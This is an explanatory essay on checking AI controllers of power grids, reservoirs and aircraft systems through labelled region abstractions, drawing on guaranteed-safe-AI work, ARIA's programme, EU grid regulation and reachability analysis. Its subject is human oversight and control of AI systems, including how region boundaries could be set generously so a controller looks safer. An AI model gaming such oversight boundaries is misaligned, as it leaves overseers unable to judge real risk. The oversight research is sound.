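# Checking AI control of critical infrastructure with models made of labelled state regions

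## What a region model is and what a person is meant to check in it

A region model is a finite diagram of how a physical system can behave. It groups all the system's possible conditions into a few regions with readable labels, such as "normal" and "low", and has an arrow from one region to another wherever the system can cross from the first to the second. Computer scientists call these diagrams discrete abstractions and use them to prove properties of systems that vary continuously. A further proposal is that when an AI system runs a power grid, a water network or a supply chain, the person responsible would check and watch the diagram instead of the detailed simulation underneath.

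The plant is the physical system under control. A continuous simulator is a program that computes how the plant's real-valued quantities, such as voltages, water levels or stocks, change over time. The controller, here usually an AI system, chooses the actions on the plant, such as opening a valve or rerouting a shipment. The overseer is the person who approves, watches or overrides the controller. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, puts the AI system's task in an inner layer and the people in a layer around it, with the two linked by monitoring and intervention. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, and counts actions taken in advance or in real time as control. In that usage, an overseer who approves a controller beforehand or overrides it live is exercising control, and needs information good enough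 to act on.

### Why neither the equations nor the runs will do

An overseer who opens the simulator finds equations that each give the rate at which some quantity is changing now. To learn what state the plant will be in six hours from now, someone has to solve all of them together. If the controller is a neural network, the equations include the network too, because its actions alter the rates of change. Control room operators have no spare time for this work. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes grid operators who already monitor thousands of data points and make split-second decisions about routing and generation.

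Running the simulator thousands of times looks more promising, since anyone can read "the lights stayed on". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA, makes the obvious objection in *SDCPNs* (2026), a post on modelling languages: a run shows what to expect under one set of conditions and nothing about the conditions nobody tried. The numbers are discouraging too. If ten thousand runs under independently drawn conditions all end well, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate lies below about 3 in 10,000. To estimate a probability of one in a billion by plain repetition, ARIA notes, would take billions of runs. (Cleverer sampling methods bring that number down.)

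All of this assumes that the runs resemble future conditions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) allow that a million miles of driving without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without failing. They worry more that conditions will change, since human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them. Infrastructure has a similar problem when failures coincide. Dalrymple imagines a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts renewable output. For supply chains, *Why Supply Chains Are an Ideal Testbed for Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2026) lists a supplier failure, a port closure, an equipment outage and a surge in demand that arrive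 together. Past data may include each of these events without including all four at once.

### Regions, events and soundness in a heated room

The state of a plant is the values, at one moment, of all the quantities that determine what it does next. For a room heated under the control of a thermostat, the state is the air temperature and whether the heater is on. Temperature alone is not enough, because at 20 °C the room warms if the heater is on and cools if it is off.

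Suppose the outdoor air stays at 5 °C and the simulator consists of one equation,

dT/dt = −0.1 (T − 5) + 3u,

where T is the room temperature in degrees, time runs in hours, and u is 1 with the heater on and 0 with it off. The thermostat turns the heater on when T falls to 19 and off when T rises to 21. Between those values it leaves the heater alone. This is a hybrid system, one in which continuous change and discrete switching affect each other: the temperature triggers the switch, and the switch reverses the temperature.

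A region is a set of states treated as one and given a label. For example, temperatures below 18 °C could be labelled "cold", those from 18 to 22 °C "comfortable", and those above 22 °C "hot". Because these three regions cover every state and do not overlap, they form a partition. An event is a crossing from one region into another. The region model has a box for each region and an arrow for each possible event.

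In the simulator, a cold room warms until it is comfortable and a hot room cools until it is comfortable. After that, the temperature swings between 19 and 21 forever. There are therefore only two events, and the diagram needs one arrow for each. A modeller who looks at each boundary without keeping track of the heater would draw four arrows, because the room can cool through 18 with the heater off and warm through 22 with it on. The four-arrow diagram is still sound, meaning that it includes every event the simulator can produce. The two extra arrows, from "comfortable" to "cold" and from "comfortable" to "hot", are spurious events, which the diagram allows but the simulator cannot produce.

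Soundness matters because it means every run of the simulator follows a path along the diagram's arrows. If no path leads from the starting region to "hot", no run that starts in that region can get there. A person can check this by eye in a diagram of three boxes, and a computer can check it in one of a few million. A sound model can still raise a false alarm, because a path in the diagram may not match any run, as with the modeller's surplus arrows. This is less serious than missing a real danger, which can happen with an unsound model.

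*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the detailed system as a triple (X, X₀, f), where X is a space of states, each a list of n real numbers, X₀ is the set of starting states, and f is a function that takes each state to the next. The abstraction has a finite set of states, some of them initial, a set of action labels, and a rule for which actions each state admits. It is nondeterministic, meaning that one abstract state may have several successors, because the detailed states inside it can lead to different regions. If α(x) is the region that contains x, a region model is sound when, for every x, either f(x) is in the same region as x or the diagram has an arrow from α(x) to α(f(x)).

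The number of regions limits what a person can check. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), a grid with κ intervals for each of n quantities yields κⁿ joint regions. With three intervals for each of twenty quantities, there are about 3.5 billion regions. A diagram that a person can read therefore covers few quantities or groups many together, and somebody has to decide which quantities to include or group.

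### Three questions inside "human-checkable"

To call a region model human-checkable is to run together three questions, which have different answers and call for different checkers.

1. **Meaning.** Do the regions and their labels mark what people care about?
2. **Completeness.** Does the diagram contain every event the simulator can produce?
3. **Fit.** Does the simulator match the plant?

People have to judge whether a region's label suits the situation. A range of 18 to 22 °C labelled "comfortable" may suit an office but be wrong for a newborn's bedroom, and the sensor may be in the hallway. Calculation can't settle these questions, but once somebody has written the requirement down, a machine can help by checking whether it holds throughout a region. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* stresses that because an abstract state stands for a whole set of detailed ones,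 the modeller must distinguish a label that holds for all of them from one that holds for none. If the bedroom needs at least 20 °C, "warm enough" is true of only part of the "comfortable" region, so the modeller cannot apply that label to the region.

Practitioners report that errors of meaning are common and hard to spot. ARIA's *HASH* (2026) is an interview with two leaders of HASH, a company that builds interfaces for ARIA's safety programme.

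Dei Vilkinsons, founder and chief executive of a software firm, says that a supply chain may look like a ten-step process but contain fifty steps, twenty branches and several escalation policies. Ciaran Morinan, the firm's chief technology officer, recalls how long colleagues took to notice that they meant completely different things by "model" and "specification". The firm has software to sell, but these anecdotes are easier to believe because they concern its own difficulties.

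A machine should check that the diagram is complete, meaning that no arrows are missing. This claim covers infinitely many states, which nobody can inspect one at a time, but a proof can cover a whole boundary at once. People tend to overrate what they learn by looking at the arrows. An engineer who finds each arrow plausible has checked for spurious events but not for missing ones. Experience can still help, because one remembered crossing that the diagram lacks is enough to show that either the diagram or the simulator is wrong.

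Checking whether the simulator fits the real plant takes both a machine and a person. If the outdoor air in the example drops to −20 °C, a room at 18 °C with the heater on loses 0.8 degrees an hour and falls into "cold". The two-arrow diagram does not include this event. The proof that the diagram is complete is still correct, because it covers only a simulator in which the outdoor air is always at 5 °C. A machine can compare measurements with predictions and raise an alarm when they differ, but only for conditions that have occurred, so somebody who knows the plant has to say which conditions the simulator leaves out.

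A small mismatch between the model and the real system can also greatly weaken the guarantee from a proof that covers many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof over n steps then supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system stays safe. With hourly steps for a year and an ε of one in ten thousand, even a flawless proof about the controller supports a lower bound of only about 42 per cent.

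### How far AI acts on infrastructure today

These answers matter more when the AI system acts autonomously than when it advises, because the overseer then has to judge in advance every action the system might take. An overseer who receives advice can use a region model to judge one proposed action.

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop with grid, rail and air traffic operators from five European organisations. It reports that power grid engineers look for remedies by hand and test them in simulation, with little access to automated assistants. The industry proposes an AI system that would recommend actions against congestion, which occurs when flows exceed what the lines can carry. Grids also have automation that acts by itself, which Dalrymple describes as pre-programmed rules, such as an alarm at a set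 temperature or backup power when voltage drops.

Railways are considering a wider range of roles for AI. At one end, an AI assistant and a dispatcher would explore and validate new schedules together. At the other, an AI system would detect a disruption, choose a new schedule and carry it out, while supervisors adjusted its priorities and delay thresholds. In air traffic management, human supervisors now decide alone when to split or merge sectors of airspace, without an integrated decision-support system. The proposed AI system would recommend or implement sector plans, and in the most automated version people would only revise plans after they had been implemented. Mussi and colleagues say it is an open question whether human oversight is feasible.

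For now, much of the work on autonomous action takes place in simulators. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier stage of the same research project, lists three environments for training AI agents: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

In March 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) still listed the uses of AI in critical infrastructure as monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support, none of which gives AI control. Sharma and Pursiainen say that cascading failures are difficult for AI systems built to handle uncertainty that statistics can represent. They therefore argue for bounded autonomy, with four modes of oversight matched to a sector's task complexity, risk and severity of consequences.

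This evidence is incomplete. Accounts from five European network operators reveal little about private factories or logistics firms, and Vilkinsons warns that companies may not know everywhere AI has entered their supply chains. Still, in the published accounts, AI advises or will soon advise, and autonomous control of live networks is mostly still planned. Even when AI only advises, an overseer has little time to decide. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect, and a diagram that can't be read by then is no use for that decision.

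### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes the best-known case for checking a model as well as testing a controller. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI system itself does not need to be interpretable.

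A region model can serve as the scheme's world model, with "never enter the region *hot*" as the specification and a search through the arrows as the verifier. Soundness corresponds to the condition in the paper's definition that the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, over-approximate them. According to a footnote, a more abstract state space can make verification easier but predictions less accurate.

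The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would bring, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world). Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that human domain experts have fully audited, and level 4 of models that have been formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. A region model's diagram is closer to the aim of level 3, provided that experts can actually audit it. Even a sound region model falls short of level 4, because it is sound only relative to a simulator, which may represent the physics poorly.

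Critics may object that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model only makes explicit. I find no fault in this reply as far as it goes.

 

But an explicit assumption is only useful if someone competent reads it, and most overseers cannot read a simulator's source code. A labelled diagram is one attempt to make the assumptions readable to them.

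### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, is the largest public investment in these ideas recorded in ARIA's own documents, at about £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), the programme aimed to end by demonstrating, in at least one narrow domain, AI decision support or autonomous control that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Candidate domains included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains.

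ARIA changed the plan in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, which made specialised machine-learning work to produce the necessary skills much less valuable. ARIA stopped that part of the programme and widened the rest from assurance for the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. Dalrymple's leading candidate for the first demonstration of the toolkit's value became a formally verified firewall. Nora Ammann has since succeeded him as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

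According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis v2.0 (May 2026), ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling and made cybersecurity the initial focus. Energy, transport and supply chains are still listed for later, when the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in 2027. This amounts to a delay in putting a verified AI controller on a real grid.

In the thesis, Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must understand and audit carefully. This is a reason to use models that turn a specification into a few labelled regions and a forbidden arrow. But the auditor must then also check how the states are divided into regions, because that division is itself an assumption, and a badly placed boundary can make a dangerous plant look safe.

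Ammann also wants modelling languages that do not require state spaces to be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional, since real systems mix continuous physics, digital control, chance and neural networks. For proofs about such systems, the thesis proposes partly using learned certificates, mathematical objects that are easier to check than to find. On this view, a finite diagram is too limited to serve as the foundation, but finite diagrams make exhaustive search possible. ARIA's *SDCPNs* post acknowledges that its checks of every reachable state need a finite state space, and that extending formal guarantees to continuous states with random dynamics is an open research problem.

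One way to account for both points is to do the proof on the continuous model and compute the region model from it as a view for the overseer. The overseer can then rely on the region model only if that computation is sound. Even then, a guarantee may concern something the regions cannot express, such as how fast the temperature rises, and the overseer would approve a diagram that does not show the guaranteed property.

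## Choosing the variables, regions and labels

Whether a diagram can show the property that matters depends on the variables, regions and labels the modeller chooses before drawing any arrows. One workable procedure is to list the outcomes people want to avoid, find the variables whose values lead to each one, set boundaries on those variables and name the regions between the boundaries. A modeller who starts from the sensors instead, because the data already exist, gets regions for whatever the plant happens to measure, whether or not it relates to those outcomes.

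Take an invented reservoir that supplies a town. If the water falls too low, the outlet pipe draws in air and sediment. If it rises too high, it spills over the wall and floods the road below. Both harms depend on the water level, h, which changes according to

dh/dt = u − d.

Here u is the rate at which the pump raises the level, from 0 to 2 metres per hour, and d is the rate at which demand lowers it, from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per hour. The AI controller chooses u, and the town's water use determines d. The level is the whole state if the pump responds at once to a new setting. If the pump responds slowly, the modeller has to add the present pump rate to the state, because it also affects what happens next.

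| Region | Water level | Purpose of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-risk | below 2 m | air and sediment may enter the outlet |
| Low | 2 to 4 m | warning |
| Normal | 4 to 8 m | no action needed on account of the level |
| High | 8 to 9 m | warning |
| Overflow-risk | above 9 m | water may spill over the wall |

A level of exactly 2 m counts as Low, exactly 4 or 8 m as Normal and exactly 9 m as High, so every level has one label.

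The "Low" and "High" warnings can leave an overseer very different amounts of time to act. With the pump off and demand at its highest, the level falls by 1.0 metre an hour, so water at 4 m takes at least two hours to reach Empty-risk. With the pump at full power and demand at its lowest, the level rises by 1.5 metres an hour, so water at 8 m can reach Overflow-risk in 40 minutes. An overseer could not tell from the labels alone that "High" may require a response three times as fast as "Low".

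The list of harms also limits what a label can mean. Water at 6 m is labelled Normal even if it has stood so long that its chlorine has worn off. To cover that harm, the modeller would need a second variable, the age of the water, and splitting it into "fresh" and "stale" would turn five regions into ten. Without that variable, an overseer has to read "Normal" as "normal level" and check the water's quality another way.

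Most of the difficulty is in choosing the boundaries between regions. A modeller can take them from engineering limits, divide each variable's range into equal intervals, or compute the states from which control can still prevent the harm.

### Engineering limits: the legal states of a power grid

Power engineers have used labelled regions for decades, and European law now defines five of them. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) applies to transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids. Article 18 sets out when a grid is in the normal, alert, emergency, blackout or restoration state.

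An operational security limit is a bound that the grid operator sets on a voltage, a current or a short-circuit current. A contingency is a failure, such as the loss of a line or a generator, and each operator keeps a list of contingencies that its grid should survive. The numbers below are for continental Europe and come from the 2017 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws. Frequency deviations are measured from 50 hertz and given in thousandths of a hertz (mHz).

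| State | When a grid is in it |
|---|---|
| Normal | Voltages and power flows are within limits. The frequency deviation is at most 50 mHz, or at most 200 mHz without meeting the alert test. Reserves are sufficient for every listed contingency, and after any of them remedial actions would keep the grid within limits. |
| Alert | Voltages and flows are within limits, but at least one of three things is true. Reserve capacity has been down by more than 20 per cent for over 30 minutes and the operator cannot make up the loss. The frequency deviation, still at most 200 mHz, has exceeded 100 mHz for over 5 minutes or 50 mHz for over 15. Or at least one listed contingency would break a limit even after remedial actions. |
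| Emergency | A voltage or flow breaks a limit, the frequency fails both the normal and the alert tests, the operator has activated part of its defence plan, or essential control-room tools have been out of action for over 30 minutes. |
| Blackout | The operator's area has lost more than 50 per cent of demand, or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes, which triggers restoration plans. |
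| Restoration | An operator in the emergency or blackout state has begun to carry out its restoration plan. |

Engineers can defend these boundaries to a regulator because they can trace, for example, a current limit to the temperature at which a conductor sags or fails. A readable label can also depend on more than the present reading. A steady frequency deviation of 150 mHz counts as normal for the first five minutes and as alert after that. A region model of this scheme therefore needs a clock in its state, just as the thermostat's model needed to include whether the heater was on.

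The contingency test concerns events that have not happened. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021) describes a grid in the alert state as satisfying every constraint but lacking the reserve margin to keep satisfying them after a severe contingency. No gauge displays this, so the operator has to simulate the failures on its list, and the regulation requires it to do so at least once every 15 minutes. A grid can collapse between two such analyses, as the Iberian grid did in April 2025.

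Under one test, the grid is in the emergency state if the tools for monitoring it, switching its equipment or analysing its security are unavailable for more than half an hour, even if the load on every line is well below its limit. The drafters counted the loss of oversight as a harm in itself. Anyone building a region model for an AI-controlled plant could do the same by including a region labelled "overseer cannot see the plant".

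Labels with legal force can still overlap, though, so they don't automatically form a partition. A grid that has lost 60 per cent of its demand is in the blackout state, but if the operator has also activated its defence plan, it also meets a test for the emergency state. Or suppose reserves have been down by 25 per cent for 40 minutes and the operator cannot make up the loss, but what remains would still cope with every listed contingency. Read literally, Article 18 makes that grid both normal and alert. A control-room engineer will automatically choose the more serious label, but a programmer who turns the article into a region model has to write down the order of priority, and somebody has to approve it.

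A label's definition can also differ from the test for applying it. The regulation's list of definitions describes a blackout as the end of operation in "part or all" of the transmission system, as does a 2017 operating policy from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Losing one corner of the network would fit that description, but Article 18 requires the loss of more than half of demand or a total absence of voltage. An overseer who learned the word from the definition would misread a display that uses the Article 18 test.

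The scheme is much older than the regulation. Engineers usually trace it to Dy Liacco's *The Adaptive Reliability Control System* (1967), which sorted a grid's operation into preventive, emergency and restorative states and described a control system that combined automatic functions, human participation and an information system. After a decade of large blackouts, Fink and Carlsen (1978), in *Power/energy*, used five states: normal, alert, emergency, "in extremis" and restorative. They wanted to define control objectives for different levels and types of emergency. A good test for any proposed boundary is therefore whether the overseer's objective would change across it. If it wouldn't, the boundary may be useful in a machine's proof but is of little use to a person.

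A state can satisfy an engineering limit even when no action can prevent a later violation. The contingency test partly addresses this weakness by checking what would happen after a failure, but it covers only listed failures and the remedial actions the operator has thought of. A limit on the reservoir's level has the same weakness if the pump cannot stop before the level passes the limit.

### A uniform grid

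A modeller who has no limits to work from, or does not trust them, can divide each variable's range into equal intervals. The *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions* approach from the previous section starts this way. The method requires no knowledge of the plant, software can do it quickly, and it gives the same resolution across the whole range, including parts where nobody expected trouble.

Dividing a variable into equal intervals ignores where the harms are. If the modeller cuts the reservoir's level every 2 metres, the cuts match three of the four boundaries needed, at 2, 4 and 8 m, but miss the overflow limit at 9 m. Levels of 8.5 m and 9.5 m then share a region, so neither "High" nor "Overflow-risk" is true of all of it. Cutting every metre solves the problem but produces ten regions instead of five. Limits at values such as 8.7 m would require much finer intervals.

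The modeller also has to name the regions. A region called "Interval 7" may be sound, but an overseer learns nothing from that name. A modeller can use a fine grid for the machine's calculations and then merge its cells into a few labelled regions for people. For the reservoir, the cells from 4 to 8 m would merge into Normal. Someone still has to decide which cells belong together, but at a later stage.

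### What control can still save

Engineers who design aircraft displays draw region boundaries another way. They compute the set of states from which the system can still stay within its limits, and use the edge of that set as a boundary.

*Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* (Matni and Oishi, 2009) gives an example that amounts to a trolley on a straight track. Its position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5. Automatic brakes slow it at a rate of 3, and a person can push it in either direction with an acceleration of up to 3. The trolley is at position 4 and moving at speed 3 towards the limit at 5, which is 1 unit away.

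An object that brakes steadily at rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The trolley starts at position 4 with speed 3. If the person does nothing, it brakes at 3 and needs 9/6 = 1.5 units to stop, so it crosses the limit. If the person pushes at full strength in the same direction as the brakes, it brakes at 6, needs only 0.75 units and stops at 4.75. If the person pushes against the brakes with 2, it brakes at 1 and needs 4.5 units, far more than the distance left before the limit. In all three cases, the starting position and speed are both within their engineering limits.

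To turn this into regions, Matni and Oishi define three kinds of invariant set, which differ in what they assume about the person:

- A set is *invariant* if, whatever the person does within their full power, the automation has a response that keeps the state within the limits for ever.
- It is *user-invariant* if the automation can do this for some restricted range of human inputs.
- It is *user-assisted-invariant* if some combination of human and automatic inputs keeps the state within the limits, even where the automation alone would fail.

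Full invariance is too strict a requirement for this trolley, because a person who pushes at 3 cancels the brakes completely, and then a moving trolley never stops. Matni and Oishi therefore cap the opposing push at 2 and compute three sets. They call a state *safe* if the brakes are enough against that capped push, *marginally safe* if they are enough when the person does nothing, and *recoverably safe* if they are enough with the person's full help. The safe and marginally safe sets are both user-invariant, and the recoverably safe set is user-assisted-invariant.

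For a trolley moving towards the limit, the edge of each set is the curve where position plus v²/(2a) equals 5, with a equal to 1, 3 or 6. At position 4, speeds up to about 1.4 are safe, up to about 2.4 marginally safe, and up to about 3.5 recoverably safe. At position 1, these speeds are about twice as high, except that speed is separately capped at 5. A single limit on speed or position cannot describe these curves, and a uniform grid could only approximate them with many small boxes.

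Braking distances settle the trolley's case, but most systems have no such formula, and an engineer has to compute the sets numerically. The method works backwards from failure. The engineer gives every state a score, J₀, which is positive inside the limits and negative outside, for example the distance to the nearest limit. A program then steps backwards in time and lowers the score of any state from which the system will get into worse trouble even under the best control. A score can fall but never rise, because a system that has once broken a limit has failed, whatever it does later. When the scores stop changing, the states that still have a score of zero or more form the invariant set. In symbols, the program solves

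∂J/∂t + min[0, H] = 0, with J = J₀ at t = 0,

backwards from t = 0, where

H = max over u_c of min over u_h of (∇J · f(x, u_c, u_h)).

This is a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The function f gives the rates of change of the state x, ∇J is the slope of the score, u_c is the automation's input and u_h is the person's. The automation tries to raise the score, and the person, assumed to be an opponent, tries to lower it. The engineer sets u_h to zero to assume that the person does nothing, or replaces the minimum with a maximum to assume that the person helps. If p₁ and p₂ are the slopes of J with respect to position and speed, the trolley's three versions of H are p₁v + |p₂|, p₁v + 3|p₂| and p₁v + 6|p₂|, where the coefficients 1, 3 and 6 are the three braking rates.

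The resulting sets are nested, like contour lines. Matni and Oishi give each ring a mode in a finite diagram, and add one more for everything outside the largest set. The trolley has four modes: safe, marginally safe, recoverably safe and unsafe. Matni and Oishi argue that because the sets are nested, the state can only cross into a neighbouring ring, so the diagram is a single chain. Arrows run both ways between neighbouring modes, except that none leaves unsafe. The system may be unable to make some of the transitions shown towards safer modes.

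The paper gives the person advice for each mode. In the safe mode the person may push with up to 2 in any direction. In the marginally safe mode letting go is enough, and in the recoverably safe mode the person must help the brakes. The paper's formula for this last push, 3 times the sign of the speed, has the wrong sign. It points in the direction of travel and would cancel the brakes. In the successful trajectory earlier in the paper, the person pushes the other way. If a display used the formula, a person who followed it would push the trolley over the limit.

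"Recoverably safe" is also a doubtful name. It describes a state in which the trolley crosses the limit unless somebody acts, and a hurried reader may notice only the word "safe". "Help brake now" would be harder to misunderstand.

### From a yellow light to an aborted landing

A person often has to choose between manoeuvres, and then one set of savable states is not enough. *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) begins with a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow. The driver can brake or carry on, but must not be in the junction when the light is red. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the junction is 10 metres long.

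At the speed limit of 24 metres per second, a driver who brakes covers 36 metres while reacting and another 72 while slowing at 4 metres per second squared, so stopping takes 108 metres. A driver who carries on covers 96 metres before the light turns red. Crossing the junction takes the last 10 of those metres, so the car must be within 86 metres of the junction at the start. Between 86 and 108 metres, a driver at the speed limit will run the red light whether they brake or carry on.

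Oishi and colleagues compute one invariant set for braking and another for accelerating. The two sets overlap, which divides the states of an approaching car into four regions: both manoeuvres work, only braking works, only accelerating works, or neither does. Their proposed dashboard device turns these regions into advice such as "Slow to Stop" and "Accelerate or Brake". Most of its labels name the action rather than the car's condition, so the driver doesn't have to work out the action from the condition.

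The same construction applies to aircraft. *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) models a large passenger jet landing under autopilot. At any time before touchdown, the pilot may have to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The model's continuous variables are speed, altitude and flight path angle. Speed must stay between 55.57 and 87.46 metres per second during the landing, and between 63.79 and 97.74 metres per second during a go-around, which uses a different flap setting.

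An aircraft landing at 60 metres per second is within the limits for landing but below the minimum speed for a go-around. The label for this state should show this, because the pilot may need to go around without warning. Oishi and colleagues computed the states from which each manoeuvre is safe, then took the overlap as the region where the pilot can safely do either. They compared the pilot's display with a finite model built on these regions, using a method that their co-author Asaf Degani of NASA had developed with Michael Heymann.

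A later change to the model shows how much a boundary can depend on assumptions about people. In the 2002 model, the pilot changes the flaps as the go-around starts. Pilots sometimes change them later, and in 2008 Oishi and colleagues allowed for that. The aircraft can then gain speed before the flaps move, so the region from which a go-around is safe became considerably larger, although the aircraft's physics had not changed. Some states were still safe for landing but not for a go-around, and an aircraft has to pass through them to land.

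The full 2008 abstraction has 111 states. Oishi and colleagues derived a smaller one for the cockpit using standard techniques for shrinking finite diagrams. They report that the method predicted problems between pilots and automation in tests on a commercial flight simulator, but give no figures.

A real accident provides a harder test of the idea. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya after its crew accidentally triggered a go-around during a manual landing. The crew used the elevators to push the nose down while the automation turned the horizontal stabiliser to bring it up. When the crew gave up the landing and pulled up, both surfaces pushed the nose up, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled. In 2008 Matni and Oishi rebuilt this sequence in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, using the A300's published mode logic and aerodynamic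 data from a different airliner, the DC-8.

In Matni and Oishi's model, the crew's return to manual control moves the aircraft from the safe region to the marginally safe one. With the stabiliser so far out of position, the safe region is empty, and the aircraft stays within its limits only if the pilots leave the elevators alone. A command to climb takes it through the recoverably safe region and into a stall. Matni and Oishi say the crew knew that the aircraft was out of trim but not which actions this made unsafe. A region boundary at that point would have marked the missing information. This is a reconstruction after the fact, with borrowed data, so it supports the claim that such regions can represent the danger but is weaker evidence that the method would have found it beforehand.

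The three-level scheme exists because the cautious assumption about pilots, which treats them as a pure disturbance, is unusable. Matni and Oishi point out that under this assumption, the earlier go-around analysis would have advised the aircraft never to land. They therefore assume that an unhelpful pilot uses at most 25 per cent of the available command range, and call this a reasonable estimate for standard operation. Every "safe" label depends on that estimate, which does not cover a startled pilot who pulls twice as hard.

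### The price of computing boundaries

With three continuous variables, Oishi and colleagues took under an hour to calculate the landing regions on a coarse grid and up to a day on a fine one. The method stores a score for every point of a grid covering all the variables, so each added variable multiplies the amount of computation, just as it multiplies the number of regions. With 100 points along each axis, a fourth variable would lengthen the one-day calculation to more than three months. Computers have become much faster since 2008, but a hundredfold gain in speed allows only one more variable at this resolution in the same time.

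The Nagoya model has four continuous variables in some of its modes, and Matni and Oishi had to draw the results as a series of three-dimensional slices. A transmission grid has thousands of voltages and flows, so nobody can compute its savable states this way. An engineer can do it for one generator, one pumping station, or a simplified model with a few combined variables. Other methods handle more variables by approximating the system's behaviour and covering the sets with simple shapes. If the engineer makes the approximation cautious, the computed safe region will be smaller and may be empty.

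The reservoir has only one variable, so its savable states can be worked out by hand. Whatever the town's water use, the level rises by at least 1.0 metre an hour with the pump at full power and falls by at least 0.5 metres an hour with it off. A controller whose pump responds at once can therefore keep the water between 2 and 9 metres from any starting level in that range, which makes the whole range an invariant set. This method gives no reason to have separate Low and High regions, but the model includes them because people need time to notice a fault and act.

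The boundaries depend on what the pump can do. Suppose a new setting takes an hour to have any effect. If the pump is off, the level may fall by a metre in that hour, so only levels of at least 3 m are savable. If the pump is at full power, the level may rise by 1.5 metres, so the highest savable level is 7.5 m. High begins at 8 m, so by the time the label changed, it would be too late to be sure of preventing an overflow. If the pump fails altogether, no level is savable, because the water falls whatever the controller does.

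This suggests combining the methods. Engineering limits, which are 2 and 9 m in the reservoir, mark where harm begins. Calculating the states from which control can still prevent harm shows how far inside those limits the warnings have to start, given the slowest pump and the highest demand the modeller is willing to assume. A uniform grid helps to do this calculation and to catch trouble where nobody thought to set a limit. Where the calculation is infeasible, as in a whole transmission grid, the contingency test in Article 18 is a rougher substitute.

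### Who has the authority to set the labels

European grid law splits the authority between several bodies. The European Commission named the five states and wrote the tests for them. Each operator sets the limits used in those tests for each element of its grid, and agrees common limits with its neighbour for the lines that connect them. The operator also determines in real time which state its grid is in. Even where the law gives a number, the operator may have some discretion. In continental Europe, for example, the voltage on equipment between 300 and 400 kilovolts should normally stay between 90 and 105 per cent of a reference value, which the operator defines.

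This arrangement makes sense because the operator knows its equipment, and different transformers need different limits. Whole grids differ too. A steady frequency deviation of 150 mHz counts as an alert after five minutes in France but is normal in Great Britain, where it falls within the standard range set by the 2017 text. Under the United Kingdom's version of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*, the British operator may also propose its own figure for the loss of demand that counts as a blackout, and has to notify the regulator.

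Standards bodies also define their own labels. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, has an entry for a stable state in which the system supplies all loads, no component is stressed beyond its rating, and voltage and frequency are within tolerance. A grid in the European alert state can meet this definition, because the definition doesn't cover what would happen after the next failure. Two engineers could therefore label the same grid differently and both be right, so an overseer needs to know whose definition a displayed label uses.

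The objection to letting operators set limits is that they have an incentive to set them generously. An operator must inform every other operator in the system if its grid leaves the normal state in a way that could spread, and generous limits mean fewer such messages. The incentive is stronger with an AI controller, because its developer may be judged by how seldom the plant enters a warning region. Moving the start of High from 8 to 8.8 m would reduce the number of High events without changing the water level, but it would also reduce the shortest warning of an overflow from 40 minutes to 8.

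The people who build or train the controller should therefore not be able to move the boundaries that others use to judge it. Boundaries that mark harm should be set by whoever is accountable for that harm, which for the reservoir is the water company and its regulator. A program can compute the boundary around the states from which control can still prevent harm, but only after someone has decided how slow the pump may be, or how hard a pilot may pull. Those assumptions need the same approval as a limit, because changing them can move a boundary just as far as changing a limit can. Boundaries also need review whenever the plant changes. The regulation already requires an operator to check its limits, and update them where necessary, after a change to any element of its transmission system. For an AI-controlled plant, a new version of the controller should count as such a change if it alters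 how quickly the plant can respond.

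## Working out which events can happen

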